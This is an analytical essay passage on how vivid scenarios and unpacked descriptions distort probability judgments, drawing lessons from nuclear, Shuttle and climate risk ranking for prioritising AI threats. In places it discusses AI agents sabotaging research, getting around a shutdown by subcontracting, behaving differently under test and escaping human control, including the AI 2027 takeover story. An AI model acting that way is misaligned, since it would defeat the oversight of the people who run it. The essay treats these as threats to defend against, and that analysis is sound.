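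The point about other routes applies more clearly. Carlsmith's six premises are together enough for a catastrophe, but they may not all be necessary. The third premise would be false if safe systems were only slightly harder to build than power-seeking ones, but a careless company might still deploy a power-seeking system and cause a catastrophe. By the conjunction rule, a catastrophe is at least as probable as all six premises together, so Carlsmith's 5% is best read as an estimate for one route. It also leaves out other AI risks, such as a person using a model to make a pathogen.

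### When to expect each error

People are more likely to overestimate a threat when they judge one detailed story without a shorter version to compare it with. Overestimation is most likely when the details explain one another and nobody has estimated the steps separately. People are more likely to underestimate a threat when they multiply many cautious estimates, especially if one unknown fact, such as how well safety methods work, affects every step.

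It also helps to ask who needs everything to go right. Someone making a pathogen has to complete every step, so any single attempt is likely to fail. But if 500 people try independently, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing all the steps, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 39%. A company defending itself against sabotage also needs everything to go right, because it has to block every route on every occasion.

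To guard against both errors, the AI team can estimate how likely the broad threat is before reading any story about it, then estimate the steps and routes, and look for the reason if the answers differ. It should also compare threats described at the same level of detail. For example, subcontracting is one way an agent's work could continue after a shutdown, so it cannot be more probable than the work continuing by any means. If the team decides that subcontracting is far-fetched, it still has to consider the other ways.

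## How vivid scenarios change what people expect

The AI team has a second reason to estimate the broad threat before reading a story about it. A story can raise people's estimates without giving them any evidence, even when they know it is made up.

### Picturing an event

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the 1976 US presidential election, shortly before it took place. Those who imagined Carter winning then gave him a better chance than those who imagined Ford winning. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Imagining a good season made them more likely to predict that the team would play in a major bowl game, but did not affect their predictions of how many games it would win. Some students also had to explain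 the event they imagined, which made no difference.

Carroll attributed the effect to the *availability heuristic*, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter found similar effects in 1982. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues recount in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* that people who imagined winning a contest or being arrested came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. About 47% of homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television later subscribed to it, compared with about 20% of those who only heard a description of the service.

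These studies are small and decades old, and one of Carroll's three measures showed no effect, but later work on television suggests a similar pattern. In *The Availability Heuristic*, Kitzmann and Mistele describe a 2010 experiment by Karyn Riddle in which students who often watched the most vivid violent programmes gave higher estimates of crime.

If ease of imagining raises an estimate, difficulty should lower it. Sherman and colleagues tested this with an invented disease that was supposedly spreading on campus. Students who imagined catching it with familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, thought they were more likely to get it than students who tried to imagine symptoms that are hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Norbert Schwarz and colleagues found a similar effect in 1991. People who had to recall 12 occasions when they were assertive rated themselves as *less*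 assertive than people who recalled six, apparently because finding 12 was hard.

This matters for ranking the AI team's threats. A pathogen attack is easy to picture because everyone has lived through a pandemic. The slow handover of decisions to AI systems has no single dramatic moment, so someone who tries and fails to imagine it may conclude that it is unlikely. Asking the team for a dozen ways it could happen might make it seem less likely still, if the last few are hard to think of.

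### Missing branches

Leaving possibilities out of a description can distort estimates as much as describing a possibility vividly. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree, a diagram of the reasons a car might not start. It had six specific branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". People who saw the full tree attributed 7.8% of failures to the seventh branch.

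Another group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. Those causes now belonged under "all other problems", which should have risen to 46.8% but rose only to 14%. People gave most of the removed branches' share to the branches still shown.

Experienced mechanics made the same mistake, though to a smaller degree. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also finds that people who knew more were more accurate but still did not fully allow for what was missing. An AI expert reading a list of threats is therefore likely to give too little weight to threats the list omits, and a less knowledgeable reader will probably do worse.

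### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built a general theory around such results. In Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994), people attach probabilities to *descriptions* of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description has a level of support, written *s*, which is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of A, when the alternative is B, is

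P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Suppose a member of the AI team estimates how likely an agent is to sabotage the company's research. "Sabotage" has a support of 2 in her mind and "no sabotage" has 8, so she says 20%. A colleague then lists three ways the agent could do it. *Unpacking* the event like this reminds her of ways she had overlooked and makes the others more prominent. If the support for sabotage rises to 3.5, her estimate rises to 30%, although she has learned nothing about the agent. If the colleague had instead listed ways sabotage could fail, raising the support for "no sabotage" to 12, her estimate would have dropped to 14%.

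Doctors show the same pattern. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford a short description of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half assigned probabilities to gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had the same choices plus three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. "None of the above" got 50% on the short list. On the long list, "none of the above" and the three added diagnoses got 69% in total, and the average probability of gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%.

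The researchers also described a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack to 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv. Each physician judged one of four outcomes, and knew that colleagues were judging the others. Their average answers were:

| Outcome | Average judged probability |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives one to ten years | 55% |
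| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

Exactly one of these outcomes has to happen, so the figures should add up to 100%. Each group of physicians also gave a higher figure than the medical literature reported for its outcome. But when 149 medical students judged either the chance that the man would survive his hospital stay or the chance that he would die there, their averages were 78% and 21%, or 99% in total. The physicians therefore gave inflated figures because each was comparing one specific outcome with a vague "anything else", not because of a general tendency to exaggerate whatever a question asks about.

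Unpacking also changed what people chose to do. Another 148 medical students read about a woman with a fever and a headache, with a note that many diagnoses were possible. When the note mentioned only sinusitis, 20% of the students recommended a brain scan, compared with 32% when it also named four other, more serious conditions.

### Tetlock's experts

Scenario exercises ask people to do deliberately what Redelmeier and colleagues did to their doctors. The psychologist Philip Tetlock reported several such exercises in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Specialists on Canada and Japan estimated the chances of different futures for those countries, including Quebec's secession, and then worked through scenarios that led to each one. Afterwards, their probabilities for mutually exclusive futures added up to more than 1. The experts who were usually most open to other views and had better forecasting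 records were the most affected, because they could find something convincing in every story.

Using scenarios to rank AI threats could distort the ranking. If a team read one careful story about each threat, it might raise its estimates for all of them. The ranking would stay the same if every estimate rose by the same factor, but the estimate would probably rise most for the threat with the best-written story.

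The team can't use the sum of its estimates as a warning, because its threats could happen together. To apply Tetlock's test, it would have to divide the future into mutually exclusive outcomes, such as "no sabotage", "sabotage that someone stops" and "sabotage that succeeds".

### Lists that lower estimates

Unpacking a category into examples does not always raise estimates of its probability. In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues found that listing typical examples did not change a category's judged probability, and listing unusual ones lowered it. People gave a lower probability to death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" than to death from "a disease", although the two mean the same thing. Sloman and colleagues think the listed examples replace the ones people would have thought of themselves.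 Someone who hears "a disease" may think of cancer and heart disease, which kill far more people than cirrhosis.

Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai found in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment* that the mix of examples in a description also affects how probable people think it is. One version of a question described an Italian businessman who might travel next month to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague, or some other European city". Another version listed Warsaw, Marseilles and Helsinki instead. Across four experiments, the 1,115 participants gave higher probabilities overall to descriptions with varied examples than to descriptions with similar ones. In the first experiment, descriptions with no examples fell in between.

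*A note on superadditive probability judgment*, by Macchi, Osherson and Krantz, reports conditions in which the probabilities people assign to all the possible outcomes add up to less than 1. Support theory in its original form predicts the opposite.

Subcontracting is an unusual way for an agent's work to survive a shutdown, so a team that asked how likely an agent is to get around a shutdown "by hiring another company's agent, or in some other way" might get a lower answer than a team that left out the example. Because the size and even the direction of the distortion depend on which examples the author chose, the team can't subtract a standard correction from every estimate made after reading a story.

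### Scenarios that widen a range

The best argument for scenarios is that people's expectations are usually too narrow. When people give a range that they are 90% sure contains the true value, the true value falls outside it far more than 10% of the time. According to Derbyshire and colleagues, Paul Schoemaker (1993) tested whether scenarios help by asking participants for a best guess of some future quantity and a 90% range around it, both before and after a simulated scenario exercise. Their ranges generally widened, though scenarios that people found too extreme to believe could narrow them.

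Derbyshire and colleagues ran their own experiment with 264 participants, all of whom had degrees but were not experts on the subjects. Participants saw the number of people who died of coronavirus in England in August 2021 (2,989) and the median British house price that month (£264,244), along with diagrams of what might push each figure up or down. They then gave a high and a low value for a date in 2022. The word "surprising" produced more extreme answers than "plausible" or "probable".

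For house prices, the gap between the two values averaged roughly £190,000 when the instructions said "surprising", £90,000 when they said "plausible" and £76,000 when they said "probable". The difference between "plausible" and "probable" was small but statistically significant. For coronavirus deaths, the corresponding gaps averaged roughly 25,000, 7,400 and 5,100, but a few very large answers account for much of the 25,000. The tests were also one-sided, and with a two-sided test the coronavirus difference between "surprising" and "plausible" would narrowly miss the usual threshold for significance.

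The experiment measured the width of people's ranges, not their accuracy, so it can't show that the word "surprising" improved anyone's forecasts. It does suggest a simple way to get people past their first thoughts. A team could ask its members which AI development would surprise them most and use the answers to extend its list of threats.

At the end, participants rated 11 statements about the word in their instructions. Among those whose word was "plausible", three statements formed one group: that the causes of an outcome fit together, that it follows from "an understandable and compelling story", and that nothing would block it. Statements about likelihood and strong evidence formed a separate group. For these participants, "plausible" largely meant having a good story, which a skilled scenario writer supplies.

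Reading scenarios could both widen the range of outcomes a person expects and raise the probability she gives to one of them. Someone who reads several conflicting stories about how fast AI will progress may become less sure about the speed, which is usually an improvement. But if she then has to estimate how likely one of those stories is, her estimate may be too high.

### Imagined wars with AI

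In *The Rise of the Futurists* (2020), a Brookings Institution paper, Alexander Montgomery and Amy Nelson examine what happens when government security planners rely on fiction, war games and worst cases to anticipate conflict involving AI. Because nobody can calculate the probabilities, many planners have switched to what the sociologist Lee Clarke calls *possibilistic* thinking, which focuses on how bad an event would be instead of how likely it is.

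Montgomery and Nelson see benefits in possibilistic exercises. Planners who think in probabilities tend to round small ones down to zero. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, US agencies did not act on warnings that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons, because they considered the plot highly unlikely. The exercises can also reveal weaknesses that matter however unlikely the scenario is. Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise that simulated a smallpox attack on the United States, showed that hospitals had no spare capacity for a surge of patients, a problem in any large epidemic.

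Leaving out probabilities does not stop people from acting on implicit ones. Montgomery and Nelson argue that planners still fix on particular scenarios and treat some as likelier than others. When an agency commissions a story about a specific danger, readers come to see that danger as more likely. Montgomery and Nelson cite the psychologist Nancy Kanwisher's finding that 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 began with a surprise attack on the United States, though such an attack was very unlikely. Preparing for one meant keeping missiles ready to launch at once, which made accidental war more likely.

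Fiction can have the same influence even when nobody intends it as a forecast. President Bill Clinton increased spending on biodefence after reading *The Cobra Event*, a thriller whose premise was biologically implausible. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the example of genetic engineering, where people came to discuss hypothetical dangers as if they were real.

Montgomery and Nelson rely on published psychology and historical cases, and did not run an experiment on planners. Some of their examples are also ambiguous, since more biodefence may have been a good idea whatever Clinton's reason for it. And their advice on choosing scenarios still relies on likelihood. They complain that the story of an AI that destroys humanity to make paperclips crowds out "more likely dangers", such as an AI that deliberately seizes power. The complaint is sensible, but it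 requires comparing probabilities.

They also recommend a "minimal rewrite of the future", which excludes scenarios that depend on machine learning methods or data that do not yet exist. If planners had applied that rule strictly in 2020, they might have excluded an accurate account of 2026, a year in which AI agents have broken into real companies' systems during tests. The rule protects planners from far-fetched stories, but it can also lead them to repeat the mistake NASA's managers made.

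### AI 2027

The best-known AI scenario is *AI 2027*, which a small nonprofit called the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher whose 2021 story about the years to 2026 anticipated several real developments, including the spread of chatbots. *AI 2027* describes, month by month, how a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research and builds superhuman AI by the end of 2027. In one of the story's two endings, the company races ahead and its AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down and people keep control, though only a few of them hold much power.

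The authors presented the story as their best guess at what the arrival of superhuman AI might look like, and did not claim that it would probably happen as written. To prevent misunderstandings, they added a note to the website in November 2025 explaining that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year for the arrival of artificial general intelligence, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

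A forecaster's most likely year is easy to confuse with her median. Suppose she thinks an event has a 15% chance of happening in 2027, a 10% chance in each of the next five years, and a 35% chance of happening later or never. Her most likely year is 2027, but she thinks there is an 85% chance that the event won't happen that year, and her median is 2031. A story about the event has to be set in some year, and a reader who remembers only "2027" will think the forecast was far more confident than it was.

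The authors have also changed their forecasts since publishing *AI 2027*. In December 2025 they published a new model that put full automation of coding about three years later than the model behind the story had. They could update a model's output in an afternoon, but the story still has its original dates, and many more people have read it than the model.

Critics can correctly argue from the conjunction rule that AI 2027's month-by-month account of a company, two governments and several generations of AI has almost no chance of coming true in full. This does little to weaken the scenario, because AI 2027 never claimed that it would. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a more useful criticism in July 2025. He objected that in the fatal ending, AI transforms weapons but barely improves people's defences against them. A world advanced enough to build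 that AI would probably also have much better protection against disease and hacking.

AI 2027 defends its detail by arguing that writing a complete account revealed questions and connections its writers had missed, and that concrete predictions let people check later who was right. Buterin's objection supports this case for detail, because a vaguer story would not have shown which defences it left out. Detail therefore seems valuable to people who analyse a scenario, but it is riskier for those who only read it.

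The fault-tree experiment suggests one way *AI 2027* could mislead readers. Its two endings both follow the same very rapid progress. It has no branch in which progress slows for technical reasons, making AI safe turns out to be easy, or an early accident leads to a ban. If readers behave like the people who saw the incomplete diagram, they will divide most of the probability between the two endings.

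Nobody appears to have published an experiment that measures how probable readers think *AI 2027*, or any other AI risk story, is before and after they read it. The survey of the Harvard audience comes closest, but it concerned a public event, and its question was about existential risk in general. Any claim that AI scenarios inflate readers' estimates is therefore an inference from studies of elections, car engines and hospital patients. Researchers could easily test it by giving one group the story, a second group a one-page summary and a third group nothing, then asking all three about the same broad outcomes.

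### Whether to print the number

The experiments suggest that when a scenario leaves out probabilities, readers will probably supply their own. Carroll's students received no probabilities, only an instruction to imagine, and their expectations still changed. After a vivid story, readers' estimates are likely to be too high.

Adding a probability to a vivid scenario would not fully protect readers from its influence. In experiments by Flugstad and Windschitl, people read a doctor's probability estimate for a hypothetical operation, together with the doctor's reasons. Those who read positive reasons were more optimistic than those who read negative reasons, even though the estimate was the same. A 5% chance of catastrophe may therefore feel larger at the end of a frightening story than in a table.

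Still, a printed number gives readers something to return to after they have forgotten the story, and lets them see when the author's view has changed. Which probability the author prints matters as much, because the probability of every detail of the story coming true would be close to zero and might mislead readers into thinking the danger is negligible. It would be more useful to give probabilities for the broad outcome, such as an AI system escaping human control by 2035, and for the few steps it depends on.

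### Remedies with some evidence

Explaining how other outcomes could come about is the remedy with the most direct support. Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006) report that asking people to explain a single outcome can entrench their first theory, whereas Hirt and Markman found in 1995 that explaining alternatives helped to correct people's judgments. In a 1984 study by Hoch, people listed reasons why an event might or might not happen, and the side they considered first had more influence on their estimates. Half of the AI team could therefore begin with the reasons a threat might fail, and the other half with the reasons it might succeed.

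Redelmeier and colleagues recommend spelling out the alternatives to the possibility being judged, and comparing possibilities at similar levels of detail. For sabotage, the team would list the ways it could fail as carefully as the ways it could succeed. The agent might never attempt sabotage, the monitoring might catch it, or a reviewer might find the errors. Tversky and Koehler also found that people's estimates for the parts of an event add up to more than their estimate for the whole, and that the excess is smaller when they estimate frequencies instead of probabilities. So the team could ask in how many of 100 similar companies an agent's sabotage would succeed.

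None of these methods reveals the correct probability, and the second can overcorrect. A team that listed ten ways for sabotage to fail and only one for it to succeed would get a low estimate because of the uneven detail, just as the story's author got a high one. It is safer to show some members a detailed threat and a one-line alternative, and show other members the reverse. If the first group says 30% and the second says 10%, the team has a rough idea of how much its estimate depends on the wording. It could then use the whole range from 10% to 30% when it compares sabotage with the pathogen.

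## What happened when other fields ranked dangers without probabilities

The experiments on stories and estimates took minutes, and wrong answers had little consequence for the participants. Engineers and climate scientists have spent decades deciding which dangers to prepare for, often by asking only whether a danger was "credible" or "plausible". The histories of nuclear power, the Space Shuttle and climate research show how well this approach directed their effort.

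### Credible accidents in nuclear reactors

Early American reactors had to withstand a short list of severe accidents that engineers considered credible, known as *design basis accidents*. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how reactors are tested against them. Engineers assume, for example, that a large cooling pipe suddenly breaks and that the worst single failure of a safety system happens at the same time. The reactor passes if the fuel stays below a fixed temperature. Engineers don't have to estimate how often large pipes break.

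The US government later recruited Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the probabilities of reactor accidents. According to an American Nuclear Society history, a government safety expert named Hanauer asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The resulting Reactor Safety Study, published in 1975, built up its estimate from many smaller failures. Rasmussen's team concluded that small leaks, minor disturbances and human error contributed a great deal to the total risk. Designers had concentrated on the large pipe break, partly because a plant that could survive the biggest leak seemed sure to survive a smaller one.

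The physicist Harold Lewis then led an official review of the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the study's absolute probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure that it had "greatly understated" the uncertainty in them. Rasmussen's team had made reactors look more dangerous by giving operators no credit for improvising in an emergency, and safer by dealing poorly with single causes that disable several systems at once. Lewis said in an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that he thought Rasmussen agreed about the uncertainty.

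Even so, Lewis and colleagues thought the method was sound and wanted regulators to use it more. They praised the study for showing which kinds of accident mattered more, and complained that neither the regulator's researchers nor its rule-makers had changed their priorities to match. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew any endorsement of the study's executive summary and accepted the criticism of the study's absolute figures. Its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent the new policy to Congress on 18 January.

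Ten weeks later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the reactor core melted. The accident combined a small leak with human error, both of which Rasmussen's team had flagged more than three years earlier.

Judging accidents by whether they were credible had therefore directed too much effort to large pipe breaks and too little to small leaks. But probabilities might not have prevented the accident, since regulators had the study and made little use of it. The older approach also helped, because designers had enclosed the reactor in a containment building strong enough to withstand a severe accident, and the building held in most of the radioactive material. Lewis and colleagues noted that the thick walls and backup cooling that protect a plant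 from accidents also make it harder to sabotage.

The study's ranking also had gaps. Rasmussen's team had concluded that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk, but Lewis and colleagues were not convinced. For earthquakes, the team had used a faulty method to estimate the chance that two safety systems would fail together, even though one earthquake shakes the whole plant. Errors like this matter for anyone who hopes to keep a study's ranking while discarding its absolute numbers. The ranking is still right if every estimate is ten times too low, but it may be wrong if only the earthquake estimate is a hundred times too low.

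The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body funded by electric utilities, trusted the absolute numbers more. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the study could have understated the risk by at most a factor of four, and more likely overstated it.

### The Space Shuttle's list of critical parts

NASA sorted the Space Shuttle's dangers by severity. Engineers listed the ways each part could fail and worked out the worst effect of each failure. If a failure could destroy the vehicle or kill the crew, they labelled the part Criticality 1, or 1R if it had a backup. NASA's policy was not to fly with such parts, so engineers wrote a justification for keeping each one and managers granted a waiver.

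In January 1986 the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart after hot gas leaked through a joint in one of its booster rockets, killing all seven crew members. The National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988) examines how NASA decided which risks to accept. NASA staff told the review committee that the agency had decided early in the Apollo programme not to use numerical probabilities, and had remained reluctant to use them since.

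At the time of the accident, 2,369 items had one of the top two labels. NASA then reassessed the whole Shuttle under broader rules, and by November 1987 the number had risen to 4,686. Managers tended to argue that all these items deserved equal attention because any of them could cause a disaster. The committee thought equal attention could make the Shuttle less safe by taking managers' time away from the most likely failures. Before the accident, 56 Criticality 1 failures had occurred in flight on the orbiter (the part that carries the crew), and none had caused the worst outcome engineers feared.

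The committee recommended setting priorities by two probabilities, the chance that a part fails and the chance that the failure then has its worst effect. Suppose one part fails once in 100 flights but causes a disaster in only one of every 1,000 failures, while another fails once in 1,000 flights but causes a disaster half the time. The first part would destroy one Shuttle in 100,000 flights and the second would destroy one in 2,000, so the second is 50 times as dangerous even though it fails less often. The committee also pointed out that analysts of a modern nuclear plant typically find several million sequences of events that could melt the core, but five to ten of them account for 90% of the risk.

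NASA's screening correctly put the booster rocket on the list, but the justification for keeping the rocket in use made a plausible case for safety by including only favourable evidence. In 1982, engineers cited 1,076 successful tests of joints on the Titan III rocket and the lack of leaks in earlier Shuttle firings and flights. They left out the differences between the two rockets and the damage hot gas had done to the rubber seals on the second Shuttle flight. Nobody updated the justification when later flights damaged more seals.

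A probability based on the same selective evidence would have been just as misleading, but a statistician asked to calculate one would have needed the records of every flight. Existing data already suggested that temperature affected seal damage, but the people responsible had considered the data inconclusive. The committee used a standard statistical method to estimate the effect and the uncertainty of extending it to colder launches, though it had the advantage of knowing what to look for. It also warned NASA not to let numerical analysis override sound engineering judgment.

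The committee suggested that NASA could stop considering a failure scenario if it either had a probability below one in ten million per flight or contributed less than 0.01% of the total risk. The first limit seems safe, because even 5,000 such scenarios would add at most a 1 in 2,000 chance of disaster per flight. The second is much riskier, because 5,000 scenarios that each contributed just under 0.01% would together make up almost half of the total risk.

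NASA first responded by having each project manager use a mostly qualitative method to list the 20 items that posed the greatest risk. This produced an order, but a project with 30 serious dangers would have to leave out ten, and one with three would have to add 17 minor ones.

### Climate scenarios without probabilities

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100 and assigned no probabilities to them. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001), arguing that people must assess how likely global warming is before they can fight it.

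Without probabilities, someone deciding how high to build a sea wall may treat all 40 scenarios as equally likely. Her estimate of the flood risk will then depend on which scenarios the authors chose to write. If 10 of the 40 lead to dangerous flooding, she will put the chance at 25%. If the authors add 10 more variants of those, she will put it at 40%, though nothing about the climate has changed.

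Two of the researchers behind the scenarios, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), replied two months later in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* that researchers should study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which is most likely. This is reasonable advice for climate modellers, who can learn how the atmosphere responds to very high emissions whether or not those emissions are likely, but it doesn't help someone building a sea wall, who has to choose one height.

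The dispute returned over RCP8.5, a later scenario published in 2011, and its successor, SSP5-8.5, in which yearly carbon dioxide emissions reach about 126 billion tonnes by 2100. Many people took this path to be "business as usual", what would happen if governments did nothing more about the climate. In a 2020 article in *Nature*, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected that it had never been a forecast. GB News' *Climate scientists admit doomsday scenario no longer believable* quotes them saying that RCP8.5 "was intended to explore an unlikely high-risk future".

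The misreading affected what people paid attention to. A study of the damage from SSP5-8.5 describes a worst case, but a reader who thinks the scenario is business as usual will expect that damage. A stated probability would have made this mistake harder to make, though not impossible.

In April 2026 the team that designs scenarios for the IPCC's next report dropped the old high-emissions path. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, judged that cheaper renewable energy, new climate policies and recent emissions trends had made its emissions implausible. They replaced it with a scenario whose emissions are "as high as plausible" and removed the lowest paths, which would have required emissions to start falling quickly in 2020.

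Van Vuuren and colleagues define a plausible scenario as one with "a non-negligible likelihood of occurring", and acknowledge that this judgment is subjective. They expect people to consider the highest and lowest of their seven scenarios less likely than the ones in between, but assign no probabilities. Other researchers have published probabilistic forecasts of emissions, but Van Vuuren and colleagues think these rest on choices that too few of their peers share. They therefore used a rough probability to choose which scenarios to include, and left users to decide how much weight to give each.

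The final emissions data came out in September. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, calculates that the new high scenario leads to 3.3°C of warming by 2100, compared with 4.6–4.9°C for the highest scenarios behind the previous three rounds of IPCC reports. Under SSP5-8.5, the world would warm about 1.7°C more than under today's policies. Hausfather attributes about 0.7°C of this gap to real progress in cutting emissions, and the rest to SSP5-8.5 never having been particularly likely. Hausfather had criticised the use of that scenario for years, but the estimate suggests that many readers had been expecting a future that the scenario's designers considered improbable.

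Removing the RCP8.5 scenario caused a new misunderstanding. In *On the death of RCP8.5*, Hausfather, Peters and Forster quote President Trump's claim that a UN committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" If the designers had given the scenario a 5% chance in 2011, they could have pointed out that they had considered it unlikely from the start. They had only called it plausible, which made it easier for the president to treat it as a failed forecast.

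A level of warming can also be plausible even if one emissions path to it is not. IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7*, a note from the modellers' own consortium, warns that warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100 because scientists are unsure how strongly the climate will respond. Hausfather's 90% range for the new high scenario is 2.6–4.4°C. Planners would therefore be mistaken to stop preparing for 4°C just because SSP5-8.5 has been dropped.

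Leaving out probabilities worked fairly well for exploring how the climate might respond, but badly for telling people what to prepare for. It is less clear whether probabilities would have been accurate. An expert in 2000 might have badly underestimated how cheap solar power would become, and a confident but wrong estimate could have misled planners too.

### Fixed requirements alongside probabilities

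Engineers in other industries rarely choose between credible accidents and probabilities. Touzet and colleagues compared five industries and found that all of them combine the two approaches:

| Industry | Rules and tests that don't depend on probability | Where probability comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | The plant must withstand each design basis accident | Estimates of how often cores will melt and how much harm would follow |
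| Aviation | An aircraft must still climb safely if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off | Grades of likelihood and severity for other hazards |
| Finance | Banks must pass stress tests, such as a severe recession | Estimates of how much a bank could lose |
| Cybersecurity | Severity scores for known weaknesses | Simulations of yearly losses in money |
| Submarines | Inspectors must verify that the hull is watertight and that the vessel can recover from flooding | Mainly new hazards, such as fires in lithium-ion batteries |

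The pattern is less consistent than the table suggests. The rule about engine failure guarantees that an aircraft can survive a particular event, but a severity score for a software weakness offers no guarantee. The comparison also describes only what industries do, so it can't show how much of their safety comes from combining the two approaches.

The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme is the best evidence against relying on probabilities. It certifies a submarine only on facts that inspectors can check, such as measurements, test results and records of where the steel came from, so it does not accept probability estimates. The Navy began the programme after the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963, and has not lost a certified submarine at sea since.

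This success depends on the task being narrow. The Navy has decided that flooding is unacceptable and pays whatever it costs to prevent it, so it doesn't have to ask whether the money would save more lives elsewhere. Inspectors can also test a hull at the pressure it will face. A fixed requirement like this protects very well against one known danger, but it doesn't rank that danger against others.

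### Which lessons carry over to AI

The AI research team can use the Lewis review's distinction between comparing risks and measuring them. The team may not know whether sabotage by an AI agent has a 0.1% or a 10% chance, but still have good reason to think that sabotage through hidden errors in code is more likely than sabotage by switching off the monitoring software. Such comparisons are most reliable when the same unknowns affect both risks. The team should have less confidence in comparing sabotage with the pathogen, because an error in one estimate need not affect the other.

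The Shuttle's history is a reason not to sort AI threats by severity alone. Nearly every threat on a list of AI catastrophes could kill a great many people, so the label "catastrophic" would be no better at separating them than "Criticality 1" was at separating the Shuttle's parts. Anyone who argues that a threat is under control should also have to list the evidence against that conclusion. NASA's engineers did not do this for the booster joints.

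Climate scenarios show the value of stating a scenario's purpose. An AI company that tests its safeguards against an extreme scenario should say whether it chose the scenario because it is likely or because it is a demanding test, and should give at least a rough estimate of its probability.

Fixed requirements are harder to transfer to AI. Touzet and colleagues argue that some AI harms are so severe that their probability must be zero, and that AI therefore needs guarantees like those in other industries. Even the Navy's SUBSAFE program promises less than that, aiming for "maximum reasonable assurance". Touzet and colleagues also admit that a fixed list of credible accidents is unworkable for today's AI. People use the same model for countless tasks, new abilities appear unexpectedly, and models sometimes find ways around developers' rules. Unlike a steel hull, some AI models already behave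 differently when they suspect a test.

A company could still adopt narrower requirements, such as never giving an agent permission to change its own monitoring software. Like the reactor's containment building, such a rule could help against accidents nobody had thought of.

AI also changes much faster than reactors or the climate. According to Van Vuuren and colleagues, the previous set of climate scenarios took from 2015 to 2020 to go from emissions data to final climate simulations, and by then several of the "future" years had passed. Climate researchers could tolerate this because emissions change slowly. In five years, AI models can gain abilities that an old ranking didn't cover, so the AI team would need to revisit its ranking whenever a major new model comes out.

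The largest difference is that some AI threats involve an opponent. Touzet and colleagues note that cyber attackers adapt to new defences, which quickly makes models based on past attacks obsolete. If a machine has a pump with a 3% chance of causing an accident and a valve with a 2% chance, fixing the pump removes about three percentage points of risk. But if an attacker can choose between two routes with 3% and 2% chances of success, blocking the better route removes only one percentage point, because the attacker will switch to the other.

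Rasmussen's team deliberately left sabotage out of the Reactor Safety Study, and Lewis and colleagues agreed that nobody could estimate its probability with any confidence. The AI team can't leave out deliberate attempts to cause harm, because someone making a pathogen and an AI agent sabotaging research could both look for ways around its defences. A safeguard that blocks many routes at once, such as limiting what an agent can access, may therefore be more useful than one that blocks only the most likely route. The team should also re-estimate the likelihood of the remaining routes each time it blocks one, since they may have become more likely.

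## How AI threat models are prioritized in practice

Several of the largest AI developers have published frameworks that explain how they decide which threats deserve tests and safeguards, and plausibility is usually one of the criteria. Regulators have begun to ask developers for probabilities as well.

### Five criteria at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with AI capabilities that could cause severe harm, meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI puts a capability on its main list, the "Tracked Categories", if the risk meets five criteria:

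- *Plausible*: someone can identify a causal pathway by which frontier AI would enable a severe harm.
- *Measurable*: OpenAI can test models for abilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- *Severe*: at least one plausible threat model leads to harm on the scale above.
- *Net new*: nobody could cause the same harm, at the same scale and cost, with the tools available in 2021.
- *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people would feel the harm at once, or nobody would have a feasible way to put things right.

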